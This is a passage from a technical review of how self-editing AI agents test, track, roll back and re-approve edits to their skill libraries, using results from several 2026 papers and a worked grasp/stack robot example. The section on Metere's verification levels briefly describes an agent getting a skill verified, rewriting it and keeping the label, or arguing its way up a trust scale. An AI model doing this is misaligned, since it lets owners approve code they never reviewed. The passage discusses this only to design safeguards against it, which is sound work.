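The joint test reportedly catches 71% of the regressions between skills that separate tests miss, which is a different measure from the 71.2% in the table. The overall improvement is smaller, as the share of rounds with a broken skill fell by only about a third, from 28.8% to 18.4%. The two results are compatible if about half of the broken rounds had another cause, such as a fault inside one skill that its own test suite missed.

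### Triggers, stored data and tool formats

Yi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other kinds of link. In the first, two skills had overlapping triggers and an edit narrowed one of the triggers. In the second, an edit changed the format of data that one skill saved and the other used. In the third, an edit changed an argument name or a required field of a tool that both skills call. They also tested mixed groups of three and five skills, in which every edited skill shared something with at least one other.

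| What the skills share | Both broken, separate tests | Both broken, joint test | Missed regressions caught | Extra running time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helper | 8.9% | 3.1% | 71% | 2.3 |
| A tool format | 8.1% | 3.0% | 68% | 2.5 |
| A trigger | 9.7% | 4.0% | 64% | 2.7 |
| Stored data | 10.4% | 5.6% | 53% | 3.0 |
| Mixed, three skills | 12.6% | 6.2% | 58% | 3.6 |
| Mixed, five skills | 15.3% | 8.4% | 52% | 4.4 |

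With 180 rounds for each kind of link, the differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. Stored data looks harder, which makes sense because some faults appear only when one skill reads a record after another has written it, and a fixed set of inputs may never run the two skills in that order. In one case that SRT missed, edits to two skills together changed a key in their shared data, and neither skill's tests read that data.

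The share of missed regressions that the joint tests catch falls from 71% for two skills to 52% for five. Part of the fall arises because the 71% is for shared helpers, the easiest kind of link, while the larger groups also include skills linked by stored data. The average over the four kinds of pair is 64%, so the effect of group size is probably closer to 12 points than to 19. Some decline is expected because the joint tests are designed for pairs. Five skills form ten pairs but 26 combinations of two or more, and a fault may appear only when three particular edits occur together.

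In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the skills shared and could prepare inputs for it. An agent that edits its own library would first have to find out what its skills share. The results also don't show how common such rounds are, since Yi and colleagues selected them because the skills shared something.

### One edited helper and twelve untouched callers

In the shared-helper experiment, both skills had changed, so each had at least been tested with its own suite. If an agent edits a helper but none of its callers, SRT runs only the helper's suite, as it would for `grasp`.

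Several other steps in SRT come close to testing the callers, but none does. A merge has to pass only the suites of the two skills being merged. When SRT refreshes its suites, it also uses a shared set of 64 tasks to decide which new tests to keep. A broken caller would lower the researchers' scores on old tasks, but those scores don't block or undo any edit. SRT's skill format includes a place to record dependencies, which the admission rule doesn't use.

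A caller that breaks in this way stays in the library, still approved. If the agent edits the caller before its tests are refreshed, the caller's suite fails because of the helper, but SRT attributes the failure to the new edit. SRT may then reject a harmless change, or repair the caller by working around the fault in the helper. If the tests are refreshed first, the new tests check for the broken behaviour as the standard, even though nobody has edited the caller.

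The obvious remedy is to run the callers' suites as well. For a helper with 12 callers and eight tests per skill, that means

(1 + 12) × 8 = 104 tests

instead of eight. With three repairs, a single edit could take 4 × 104 = 416 test runs. If some of the callers have callers of their own, the number is higher still.

This would be practical if such edits were rare. Running and judging tests accounts for about 10.4 of the 14.0 percentage points that SRT adds to the running time. If one edit in ten were to a helper with 12 callers, and the rest had no callers, the average edit would need 2.2 test suites. The added time would then rise to roughly 26%.

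When SRT refreshed only the test suites of changed skills, the added time rose from 13.2% to just 15.6% as the library grew from 10 to 400 skills. Yi and colleagues conclude that the added time depends on how many skills change, not on how many the library contains. But this is partly because SRT doesn't test the unchanged skills that depend on the changed ones.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than time. With one suite per edit, SRT rejected 8% of the harmless constructed edits. If 13 suites each made this mistake independently, they would block about two thirds of harmless edits to the helper:

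1 − 0.92¹³ ≈ 0.66

The real figure should be lower, because the suites would share some of their errors and the callers' own instructions haven't changed. Still, each suite added to the gate makes it harder to pass every test. One remedy is to rerun any failed caller test with the old helper. If the test still fails, the edit probably didn't cause the failure.

A gate could also run only the caller tests that use the helper. SRT could often select these from the tool calls it saves from past runs, much as Rothermel and Harrold's method selects tests for ordinary code. If half of each caller's tests use the helper, the total drops from 104 to 56. The saved calls might not include those made inside a skill's code, though, and the gate would then skip tests it should run.

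### Finding the callers

All of these calculations require a list of the 12 callers. A program can produce most of that list for a library of Python functions by searching the code for the helper's name. Dependencies are harder to find in folder skills, because they may appear in a header field, in a sentence of the instructions or in a command inside a script.

Jia and colleagues built a tool, SkillDepAnalyzer, that collects clues from all three places. It then considers the context, because a skill probably needs a package if it includes an instruction to install it, but may not need one that appears only in an example. It looks for other skills by repository and file path as well as by name, because many public skills have the same name. It records doubtful matches as notes, not dependencies. Finally, it repeats the process for each skill it finds, keeping a list of visited skills so that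 circular references don't cause an endless loop.

Two researchers labelled 500 skill files by hand to test the tool. The tool found 98% of the links to other skills, and 95% of the links it reported were correct. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a general language model, found only half of the links when given the same files and a fixed prompt. Conventional tools for listing a program's components can't detect links between skills because they look only for software packages.

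A 98% rate is high, but a complete list of callers requires finding every link. If the tool misses links independently, it will find all 12 callers about 78% of the time (0.98¹²). The test also counts only dependencies that a careful reader could find in the text, so two skills that read and write the same file without mentioning each other would count as unrelated.

Indirect dependencies make the problem larger. For example, 1,495 public skills directly depend on the package rimraf, which deletes files and folders. Another 5,160 depend on it only through a skill they reuse, so a list of direct dependents would leave out more than three quarters of the total. One web-design skill directly depends on only three skills and no packages, but through those skills it depends on 1,754 packages.

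About 30% of the skills with dependencies also have a circular reference somewhere in their dependency graph. For example, a skill for designing security alerts and another for searching for attackers refer to each other, and a third skill relies on the first. Such a group has no natural testing order because each member depends on the other being correct. Jia and colleagues recommend that package managers treat these groups as single units, and it makes sense to approve them that way too.

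They also recommend that each skill carry a typed list of the skills, packages and services it uses, and that developers record the exact version and source of everything they reuse. These records would make it much easier to trace what a skill relies on. To find which skills call a given skill, a developer has to search the records of every skill that might use it. The owner of a private library can do this, but the author of a public skill can't see the private skills that call it.

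### Links that a program infers

A program can also infer links between skills from their inputs and outputs. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help agents find all the skills a task needs. A program compares each skill's listed outputs with the listed inputs of the others and adds a dependency link when they overlap enough. A language model then examines up to eight candidates for each skill and adds more links, including links between steps of the same workflow and between skills that can replace each other.

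For a library of 200 skills, the program found 173 links, and 59 skills had none. Some of those 59 may be independent, but others may have links that the program missed. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 40 links from a slightly stricter version of the graph and judged all of them valid, although six had the wrong type. They could not measure how many true links were missing, because nobody has labelled the full set by hand. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a skill has no dependents just because the graph shows no links to it.

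The links carry useful information. With a library of 1,000 skills, an agent's average score on SkillsBench was 34.4% with the full method and 29.3% without the graph. The benefit came from following links backwards, from a skill to the things it needs. When the program followed them only forwards, from a skill to the skills that use its output, the score fell to 25.3%. An auditor needs the forward links after an edit. These links are a poor guide to what a task requires, so the scores don't show whether the lists of dependents are complete.

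A graph that works for retrieval may also be too unstable for an audit. Liu and colleagues varied how much overlap the program required between outputs and inputs. The number of candidate links rose from 46 at the strictest setting to 172 at the loosest, but the share of needed skills that the agent retrieved barely changed. The same choice of setting could change the number of skills an auditor has to retest almost fourfold.

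Rebuilding the graph changes it too. Liu and colleagues built it three times from the same skill records, with the language model's randomness set as low as possible. On average, two builds shared only 61% of the links found in either one. When the model also filled in missing inputs and outputs again for each build, the overlap fell to 30%. A caller could therefore disappear from the list even though no skill had changed. They recommend saving and versioning the completed records instead of regenerating them. This matters even more for audits than for retrieval, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether an edit or the rebuild removed a link.

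### Contracts and the spread of risk

*SkillOps* asks for more information about each skill at the start, in the form of a contract with five parts. These are the precondition, the operation, the artifact it produces, a validator that checks the artifact, and the known ways in which the skill fails. SkillOps uses the contracts to draw four types of link:

- *Dependency*: one skill's artifact can satisfy part of another's precondition.
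- *Compatibility*: the artifact has the type that the other skill expects.
- *Redundancy*: two skills have equivalent preconditions and artifacts.
- *Alternative*: two skills reach the same goal through different operations.

In SkillOps, a dependency link without a compatibility link means that two skills belong in sequence but their formats don't match. SkillOps then inserts an adapter to convert one format into the other.

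This would catch the edit to `grasp` only if the contract were detailed enough. Both versions match if the artifact's type is "three numbers", but the new version doesn't if the type is "a point in the room's coordinates", provided that the agent updates the contract when it changes the code. The two skills also have no dependency link by the definition above, because `stack` calls `grasp` while it runs and doesn't need a grip point beforehand, so the output of `grasp` isn't part of `stack`'s precondition. Two skills that merely share a helper wouldn't have a link either.

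SkillOps estimates how risky each skill is from its record, including how often it fails and whether it has a validator. It then passes risk along the dependency links by repeatedly calculating

Rₜ₊₁(s) = (1 − α) · r(s) + α · max Rₜ(p)

where r(s) is the skill's own risk, p stands for the skills that s depends on, and the maximum picks the riskiest of them. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that risk carries over. Because α is below 1, the values always settle down, even if the links form a circle.

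Suppose `download_prices` has a risk of 0.8. `clean_prices` uses its output, and `plot_prices` uses the output of `clean_prices`. On their own, `clean_prices` and `plot_prices` each have a risk of 0.1. The formula doesn't cover a skill with no dependencies, so assume `download_prices` keeps its own value. With α = 0.5, the risk of `clean_prices` becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The table gives the final values for α = 0.5 and α = 0.8.

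| Skill | Own risk | Final risk, α = 0.5 | Final risk, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `download_prices` | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `clean_prices` | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| `plot_prices` | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

If SkillOps adds a validator to every skill that lacks one and has a risk above 0.5, the higher value of α protects both of the later skills and the lower value protects neither. *SkillOps* doesn't report the value of α it used.

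A more basic limitation is that the formula spreads the risk of failure but doesn't count an edit as a risk. The rewritten `grasp` still picked up blocks, so its failure rate would stay low and it would have little risk to pass on. The failures would show up in `stack`, so the formula would flag skills that depend on `stack` but never `grasp` itself. A library could fix this by raising a skill's own risk after each edit until its dependents have passed their tests again.

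The main test used 185 household tasks from ALFWorld. A plan counted as a success only if its steps matched a stored sequence exactly, so the test measured planning, not execution. SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative, a planner that asks a language model to rank the skills. Some of that lead may come from SkillOps having better information about the tasks. In a separate comparison, both systems scored 79.5% when given the exact objects and places involved. Without those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%.

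Passing risk along the links raised success by 0.5 percentage points in a library of 1,000 skills and by 0.6 in one of 2,000. Each gain amounts to one extra success in 185 tasks. The paper acknowledges that this step doesn't improve task success in the current system, because the agent ignores validators when it chooses skills for a plan.

None of the experiments edits a working skill and then checks the skills that depend on it. The closest are the tests with larger libraries, which include skills with a deliberately wrong output type. A program can catch this error by comparing the declared type with what other skills expect. Edits that change what a skill does but not its declaration are more dangerous because this check would miss them. SkillOps does show that a maintenance pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second once contracts exist, but keeping those contracts accurate is the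 difficult part.

### What a graph can record before a run

Direct calls between functions are the easiest links to record. *EvoSkill3D* (2026), in which agents write programs that build 3D models, keeps code dependencies in a graph without cycles, separate from its looser links between related skills. It checks dependencies before it publishes a revised skill. Because the graph has no cycles, a gate can test the edited function first and then work outwards through its callers. Such a graph would lead from `grasp` to `stack` at once, but it wouldn't show that the returned numbers now mean something else. Detecting that change takes either a precise contract or a run of `stack`.

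A graph can also record which tools a skill calls, with which arguments, and which data stores it reads or writes. It can then be used to list the skills that a new tool format or file format might affect. Whether those skills still work may depend on the order in which they run and on what earlier runs left in the store, as the low catch rate for stored data suggests.

A program can compare trigger descriptions and mark pairs of skills that might compete for the same requests, but which skill the agent picks depends on the model, the wording of the request and all the other descriptions in the library. An edit to one skill's trigger can therefore affect another skill that the graph doesn't connect to it, and only a run with real requests will show this.

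Similarly, for physical links, a graph can record that Place follows Lift in the cube-stacking chain, but not whether the two skills still work together after someone retrains Lift.

Records of past runs can fill some of the gaps. If one skill reads a file that another wrote, the library can add a link even though neither skill's text mentions the other. Graph-of-Skills doesn't learn from runs this way, so a link it misses at the start stays missing. But records cover only what has already happened, so if one skill prepares a quarterly report from data that another saves every day, the link may not appear for three months. After an edit to a widely used helper, a sample of complete tasks is therefore worth running as well as the tests of every known caller.

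## An error that entered the version history, and what rollback can undo

Some bad edits will pass any set of tests, so a library also needs rollback, which returns a skill or the whole library to an earlier version. Rollback helps only if that version was sound and still works with the skills and tools around it. In one experiment in *Agent Skills Under Change*, a version saved for rollback already contained the error.

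### One bad rewrite, eight wrong versions

The paper introduces LifecycleSkillBench, a benchmark for skills that must change because a fact, a tool or a rule has changed. Each change is paired with affected tasks, which fail until the skill adapts, and protected tasks, which worked before and should still work afterwards. An update succeeds only if the affected tasks recover, the protected tasks still work, the agent follows the new rules and the required output exists. Rejecting a bad update preserves the old version, but it counts as a failure if the affected task stays broken.

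The researchers wrote specifications for 385 changes. They have run and checked only 19 test conditions, some of which come from outside that list. They compared ways of updating a skill on separate, smaller cases, including four sequences of 16 updates each. The stored state held tool definitions, example calls and facts. Most updates required the model Qwen3.7-Plus to make one small change. For example, when a tool began to require the number of years as text, a call had to send "20" instead of 20. Twelve of the 64 updates were rollbacks. After every update, a program compared the whole state with the correct one.

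In one version of the experiment, the model rewrote the complete state at every step. At step 8 of the first sequence, it got one field wrong. Each later step started from the previous version, so the error stayed and was also saved in a checkpoint meant for rollback. The state became correct again only at step 16, which restored the initial version. Of the 64 states, 56 were correct, and this one mistake caused all eight failures.

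A test of only the newest change would have missed the error at steps 9 to 15. A content hash wouldn't have helped either, because it only shows whether a checkpoint has changed since the agent saved it, and the agent saved this one with the error already in it.

### Catching the error before it is saved

The other version of the experiment used CoordinateClosure, the paper's own update method, and ended with all 64 states correct. The full method works as follows:

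1. The model reads a notice of the change and decides what it affects: facts, tool interfaces, running conditions or rules of behaviour. The paper calls these four categories coordinates.
2. It writes a typed patch, which gives the category, the place to edit, the old content and the replacement. The patch also marks the parts that must not change.
3. A program follows the declared dependencies from the edited items and checks everything it reaches.
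4. If a check fails, the model gets the location of the error and the requirement it violated, and may try a repair.
5. The program replays affected and protected tasks with the new version. If any fails or gives an unclear result, the old version stays.
6. For a rollback, the program restores a verified checkpoint directly, without asking the model to write anything.

Step 3 covers the edit's whole dependency closure, but the program rewrites only what needs to change. It follows only declared links, so it can't detect an unwritten convention such as the coordinates that `stack` expects.

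The model made one bad proposal in each version of the experiment. With patches, it came at step 10 of the third sequence, where the patch failed its check and a fixed rule repaired it before it entered the history. The full rewrites had no such repair step, so the bad proposal went into the history. The perfect score with patches is therefore better evidence for checking each version before saving it than for any particular format of edit.

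A direct comparison of formats also gives typed patches only limited support. With Qwen3.7-Plus, typed patches passed the first check in 63 of 64 states, and ordinary patches passed in 44. With a second model, GLM-5.2, the figures were 55 and 49. Part of the gain came from having fewer patches that the program could not read. There were ten fewer with Qwen and six fewer with GLM, which could explain about half of Qwen's gain and all of GLM's. After the same repair step, both formats reached 64 out of 64.

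The scoped edits did use far fewer tokens than rewriting. Over the four sequences, CoordinateClosure used 42,225 tokens and rewriting used 958,833, a reduction of 95.6%. That is roughly 800 tokens per patch and 15,000 per rewrite. Patches used fewer because they made small changes to a large state without reading and writing all of it. In another test with small workflows, complete rewrites were correct at the first attempt in all 16 cases, compared with 7 for ordinary patches and 6 for typed ones. The rewrites also used about half as many tokens as the typed patches. A full rewrite may therefore be the better choice for a skill of a few lines, provided that something checks it.

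A further experiment shows which errors the dependency check and the replay each catch. A shop's tool had changed its address and the names of two arguments. The researchers constructed all 16 combinations of old and new address, old and new argument names, and an unrelated operation that either worked or didn't. The dependency check rejected the 12 combinations that mixed old and new values for the address and argument names. Replay then rejected three of the other four, two because they were entirely out of date and one because it had adapted correctly but broken the unrelated operation. Checking dependencies first cut the number of task runs from 32 to 8 without changing any decision.

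These results have serious limits, most of which the paper states. The steps within each sequence share a history, so the 64 states are not 64 independent tests. The change notices also specify the right result so completely that an ordinary program can produce all 64 states without a language model, and few real changes are described so fully. A correct state also doesn't guarantee that the agent handles the whole task correctly. In a separate test, an agent recorded an exchange of goods correctly in the database but told the customer that the saving was $38.32, when it was $41.64.

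### Restoring `grasp` without `stack`

Even a sound checkpoint can cause damage when the agent restores only one skill. After the edit to `grasp`, suppose the agent notices that its blocks land in the wrong place and adapts `stack`. The new `grasp` returns the grip point relative to the block's centre, so `stack` no longer needs to subtract anything:

```python
def stack(block, spot):
    grip = grasp(block)       # now relative to the block's centre
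    move_gripper(spot + grip)
    release()
```

For the same block, `grasp` returns (0, 0, 1), the gripper moves to 1 cm above the chosen spot, and the block lands correctly. A week later, the agent finds that the new `grasp` drops heavy objects and restores the original. The original returns (40, 10, 3) in the room's coordinates, and the adapted `stack` adds all three numbers to the chosen spot's coordinates.

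| Version of `grasp` | Version of `stack` | Where the block lands |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | On the spot |
| Rewritten | Original | About 41 cm to one side |
| Rewritten | Adapted | On the spot |
| Original | Adapted | About 41 cm to the opposite side |

Each of the four versions in the table works in one combination and fails in another, so a rollback has to restore a set of versions that worked together. The agent can check which skills in the dependency closure of `grasp` have changed since the original `grasp` was in use. It then has to restore those skills too, or test them with the old `grasp`. If it restores `stack`, it has to do the same for the skills that rely on `stack`.

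Skills written since the edit are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent has added `sort_rulers`, which was built on the new `grasp` and has no older version. The agent must adapt `sort_rulers`, retire it, or keep two versions of `grasp`.

Programmers use a lock file to record the exact version of every component in a working combination. An agent could save such a list with each checkpoint, and it should also keep the reasons for each change. *SkillLens* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing and refining skills, recommends preserving the cases that prompted a change, the evidence for it, what remained uncertain and what happened on the next run. With these records, an agent could choose the last version that passed a relevant test, which may be older than the last version it saved.

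Rollback also restores only what the library stores. If the newer version of a skill wrote records in a new format, those records remain, and the older version may not be able to read them. Rolling back doesn't unsend an email that the faulty version sent or rebuild a stack that it knocked over by dropping a block.

### Old copies, whole snapshots and grouped edits

Some systems keep every old version of a skill but have no simple way to use one again. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, whose skills are small programs that check an agent's next action and can change it. When HASP revises a skill, it saves the new version under the next number and keeps the old one on disk so that people can replay past runs. A log records every decision and review score. But HASP loads only the highest-numbered version, so to go back, someone would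 have to remove the newest copy or save the old code again under a higher number.

This arrangement helps people find out what ran last month, but it does little to contain a bad change. With no checks on new skills, HASP's accuracy on web-search questions was 36.3%, even though the old copies were on disk. Accuracy was 59.3% when the library never changed and 60.3% with all checks in place. The agent's model was training on runs that used the library, which probably widened the accuracy gap, so the figures don't measure the harm from bad skills alone.

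*SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) can return to any earlier state of the skill library. It stores each version of the whole library as a point in a graph, with arrows to the versions made from it. The main line, called the trunk, tries an update with every batch of training tasks, while branches start from older versions and try other updates. Restoring a version brings back `grasp` and `stack` as they were together, but it also undoes every unrelated improvement made since.

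SkillVine records which validation tasks each version solved, as well as its average score. It uses these records to find old versions that can do things the trunk can't. Part of its formula for choosing where to branch is

C = a / F − β · b / S

where F and S are the numbers of tasks that the trunk's current version fails and solves, a is how many of the failed ones the old version solves, and b is how many of the solved ones it fails. The number β sets the weight of these losses. Suppose the current version solves 60 of 100 tasks and an older one solves 55, including 12 that the current version fails. The older version then fails 17 tasks that the current one solves. With β = 1, C is 12/40 − 17/60, or about 0.02, so the older version gets a small bonus in spite of its lower total. The same records would give an auditor a list of 12 tasks to examine for possible regressions.

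SkillVine had the best test score in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, and its best final libraries all came from branches. This is some evidence that the newest version is often not the best starting point for the next edit. But branches may also have had more chances to produce the best library, because SkillVine can update several of them for every update to the trunk.

Testing edits one at a time can miss improvements that require changing interdependent skills together. SkillVine tests this way on its branches whenever the trunk has rejected an update from the same batch, and it keeps an edit only if validation accuracy rises. If the tests include stacking, the new `grasp` could fail with the old `stack`, and the `stack` adapted to it could fail with the old `grasp`. SkillVine would then reject both edits, although they work as a pair.

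Shang, Ge and Guo (2026), in *GraphSkillAA*, avoid this by treating linked edits as one group, which the system keeps or undoes as a whole. GraphSkillAA stores short rules in a graph, and the agent reports which rules and links it used for each answer. After an edit, a local test reruns the failures that prompted it, the examples that used the edited rules, any examples with missing records, and some related examples. The group survives if

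fixed > broken + unresolved

where "fixed" counts wrong answers that became right, "broken" counts right answers that became wrong, and "unresolved" counts the original failures that remain. A second test then combines all surviving groups and runs the complete set of examples. If the combined graph doesn't fix more answers than it breaks, the system restores the graph from the start of the round.

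The second test matters because edits can have effects that the usage records don't predict. For GPT-5.6-sol, Shang and colleagues used part of each set of examples to measure how often answers went wrong on examples the local test had skipped.

| Benchmark | Examples covered by the local test | Other examples that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 41.3% | 3.4% |
| LiveMath | 27.8% | 9.9% |
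| DocVQA | 6.3% | 3.0% |

On LiveMath, this comes to about 25 newly wrong answers per round outside the local test. Shang and colleagues suggest that the edited graph led the model to choose different rules, or that separate repairs interfered with each other. Some of the losses may also be due to chance, which rerunning the unchanged graph would show.

Undoing a round did not stop later progress. On DocVQA, the system rejected the second round of edits and accepted new ones in the third. Both tests count only net gains, so a round that fixes 30 answers and breaks 25 enters the library. A separate limit on losses, like Recursia's, could protect the tasks that matter most.

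### Pins and two versions at once

With an "always the latest" rule, every caller of `grasp` gets the same version. The original `stack` needs room coordinates, while `sort_rulers` needs coordinates relative to the object, so no single version works for both. Pins let `stack` keep version 1 while `sort_rulers` uses version 2.

Python's ordinary name lookup doesn't support this, because `grasp` refers to only one function at a time. The agent could store the versions as `grasp_1` and `grasp_2` and write the exact name into each caller. Alternatively, the library could look up `grasp` separately for each caller from a list of pins. Either way, an old version has to stay in the library as long as something uses it. If the gripper's control software changes, both versions may need an update.

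Pins also don't protect skills that exchange data. Suppose a third skill, `tidy_desk`, takes a grip point from `sort_rulers` and passes it to a skill that expects room coordinates. Each skill uses the version of `grasp` it was tested with, but the receiving skill still misreads the grip point as room coordinates.

A library can combine pins with regular updates. When `grasp` gets a new version, the agent tests each dependent with it and moves the pin only for those that pass. `place_in_bin` would move to the new version at once, and `stack` would keep the old one until somebody adapted `stack`. This protects `stack` only if its tests place blocks from several starting positions. Otherwise `stack` may pass by luck, and its pin will move too.

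### What a version label is worth

Many software packages use semantic versioning, which gives users an option between pinning one exact version and always taking the latest. A version such as 2.4.1 has a major, a minor and a patch number. A change that could break existing uses should raise the major number, new features that keep old uses working raise the minor number, and compatible bug fixes raise the patch number. Software that depends on the package can then accept any version 2 release automatically and wait for a review before moving to version 3.

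The scheme depends on accurate labels, and many have been wrong. In their 2017 paper *Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in the Maven Repository*, Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser examined more than 100,000 files from Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change, and minor releases did so about as often as major ones.

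*Breaking Bad? Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in Maven Central*, a 2022 replication by Ochoa, Degueule, Falleri and Vinju, found that 83.4% of upgrades followed semantic versioning rules and that compliance had improved over time. Only 7.9% of the programs that used these packages were affected, because most breaking changes were in code that none of them called.

Both studies looked for changes that a program can detect by comparing declarations, such as a missing function or a different argument type, so the edit to `grasp` would have counted as compatible. In their 2024 study *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, Jayasuriya, Terragni, Dietrich and Blincoe looked for changes in behaviour by updating old dependencies in Java projects and rerunning the projects' own tests. In 2.3% of the updates, changed behaviour caused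 tests to fail, and most of these updates were not major releases. The true rate is probably higher, since a project's tests cover only part of what it does.

An agent that labels its own edits is likely to do worse than these developers in at least one respect, because it chooses the label with the same understanding that produced the edit. If it didn't realise that `stack` relied on room coordinates, it would call the new `grasp` a patch, and any dependent that accepts patches would receive it automatically.

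Agents also tend to edit prose, which has no declarations for a tool to compare. In *VCE-Skill*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) classified 400 changes made by skill-editing systems in each of two task areas. The written instructions were affected by 372 changes in one area and 379 in the other, while people's changes to public skills were spread more widely over scripts and other files. A new sentence in a skill's instructions may change its behaviour completely or not at all, and users can't tell which from the version number.

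A private library has one advantage over Maven Central, because its owner can usually find and run most of its dependents. It makes sense to assign the label after running them, and to treat the agent's own label as a description of its intent.

### When the old version has stopped working too

A rollback restores a skill's old text, but the website or service the skill uses may have changed since that text was written. In one test in *Agent Skills Under Change*, the gate correctly rejected a faulty update, but the library then kept a version that called an address the tool no longer used, so the task still failed.

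*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) shows that a web skill can succeed less often even if the skill itself hasn't changed. Across several methods for learning these skills, average success was 41.0% under the original conditions. It fell to 35.2% when what the agent perceived changed, and to 18.7% when the conditions for carrying out the steps changed. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help if that version also relied on the original conditions.

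Selective revision is usually the right response. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gives an agent a set of skills for a software project and the official list of code changes in the project's next release. The agent must find the affected passages, remove what is out of date and keep the rest. The benchmark counts a complete rewrite as a failure if it drops useful knowledge, which is consistent with the losses Guo and colleagues found when models rewrote skills without feedback.

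Someone first has to notice that a skill is out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which lists the outside conditions that a skill relies on and checks them. It ignores values that play no part in the procedure. For example, it checks a package version in an installation command but not in a comment. In 599 cases with no relevant change, SkillGuard raised no false alarms, whereas checks that tested every value had a false-alarm rate of 40%. With its best model, SkillGuard found 76% of known changes, so a skill that passes its checks may still be out of date.

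SkillGuard's reports also helped with repairs. A model fixed 78% of outdated skills in one round when told which condition had failed, and 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. This comparison overstates the benefit because, for simple replacements, the test required the exact new value to appear in the skill. SkillGuard supplied that value when it was available, and a model without it had little chance of passing.

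The same kind of list would help before a rollback. If each saved version recorded the services, formats and package versions it relied on, a program could check them against current conditions before the agent restored that version.

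## What an approval still covers after an edit

When an agent rewrites a skill or restores an old version, its owner has to decide which earlier approvals still count. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that an agent may not change a loaded skill during a session unless a person, or a written policy chosen by a person, allows it. A log would record every attempted edit, the decision, and the skill's content hashes before and after. An edited skill would count as a new skill and have to pass verification again before the next session.

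Each skill has one of four verification levels. The level determines when the agent must ask before taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment.

- *Unverified* is the default. The agent asks before every irreversible action.
- *Declared* means that a trusted person has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its list of permitted actions. The agent asks only before irreversible actions outside that list.
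- *Tested* means that the skill has also passed a trial alongside agents with instructions to delete and alter files.
- *Formal* means that a program has checked a proof of the skill's limits. Metere includes this level for the future.

The rule exists mainly because an agent could otherwise get a skill verified, rewrite it, and keep the label. Metere uses fixed trust levels because an agent might argue its way up a sliding scale. The levels also reduce how often people are asked to confirm an action. Metere expects people who have to confirm every irreversible action to start agreeing without reading, though the paper's experiments don't measure this.

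An edited skill presumably counts as unverified until someone verifies it again, so an agent that often improves its skills would also interrupt its owner with questions more often.

"Tested" also means only that, in a trial, the changes in the agent's surroundings matched the log of approved actions. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison found every fault that Metere had inserted and raised no false alarms. That shows only that the program works as designed, because the comparison must by definition detect faults of those kinds. The comparison doesn't check whether an action was correct. If `stack` has permission to move a block and puts it 41 cm from the right spot, the log still matches the change and the skill passes.

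### An edited helper and an unchanged hash

Metere ties each test result to the hash of the skill that passed, and that hash doesn't cover other skills that the skill calls. Suppose `stack` calls `grasp` and both are at the "tested" level. If a person lets the agent rewrite `grasp`, the new `grasp` has to pass its trial again, but `stack` keeps its label even though nobody has tried it with the new `grasp`.

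If the new `grasp` needs no additional permissions, `stack` can't use it to take any new kind of action. The reviewer's approval therefore still covers what `stack` is allowed to do, but not whether it puts blocks in the right place.

One repair is to tie the approval to everything the skill relies on. For a skill s that directly calls the skills d₁ to dₖ, the library calculates

A(s) = H(text of s, A(d₁), …, A(dₖ))

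where H is an ordinary hash function. `grasp` calls nothing, so A(grasp) depends only on its own text. A(stack) depends on the text of `stack` and on A(grasp), so it changes whenever `grasp` does. The same happens through longer chains, because each combined hash already includes the ones below it. Skills that refer to one another in a circle have no starting point for this calculation, so the library would have to hash the whole circle as one unit.

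Editing a widely used helper voids many approvals. If a helper has 12 callers, correcting a spelling mistake in one of its comments voids 13 approvals, its own and its callers', although every program runs exactly as before. If each caller had three further callers of its own, the correction would void 1 + 12 + 36 = 49 approvals. Students in Yi and colleagues' study took about a minute to judge an edit when they had test results. At that speed, renewing the 13 approvals would take about 13 minutes.

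A library could reduce this work by keeping two records for each skill. The first would show that a person has read the skill's text, and would stay valid until that text changed. The second would hold the skill's test results, and would become invalid whenever the combined hash changed. After an edit to the helper, a person would read only the helper, while a program reran the tests for all 13 skills and reported any failures. The program would catch a problem in `stack` only if that skill's tests covered it.

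The combined hash, like a dependency graph, covers only the links that the library has recorded. It could also include the language model's version, which affects every skill written in prose, but then each model update would void every approval that covers such a skill.

Metere's scheme also restricts rollback. Each signed skill has a version number that can only go up, and once the system has seen a newer version, it rejects the older one. This stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known weakness, but an owner who wants the old `grasp` back also has to sign it again under a higher number.

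### Why a similarity score can't renew an approval

A hash shows that a file has changed but not how much. Renaming a variable and adding a malicious instruction both produce a completely new hash. *Per-Component Skill Identity* (Liu, Wu and Li, 2026) introduces a fingerprint that changes only slightly when a skill changes slightly, so a program can identify a rewritten skill as a version of a known one.

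The method treats a skill's instructions, code and tool declarations separately. For each part:

1. A language model turns the text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. A program divides the space of possible vectors in two, at random, 320 times. For each division it records one bit, which shows the side that the vector falls on.
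3. To compare two skills, the program counts the bits that differ. The similarity is 1 − (differing bits) / 320.

Two vectors at an angle θ, in radians, have an expected similarity of 1 − θ/π. Even unrelated skills share many words, so their parts typically score about 0.68. Liu and colleagues count two skills as near copies if their overall score is at least 0.85.

Liu and colleagues tested the fingerprint by having a language model rewrite five skills in ten ways each, including rewording the instructions and translating the code into another programming language. The fingerprint matched 49 or 50 of the 50 rewrites to their originals, depending on the run. Nobody tested whether the rewritten skills still worked.

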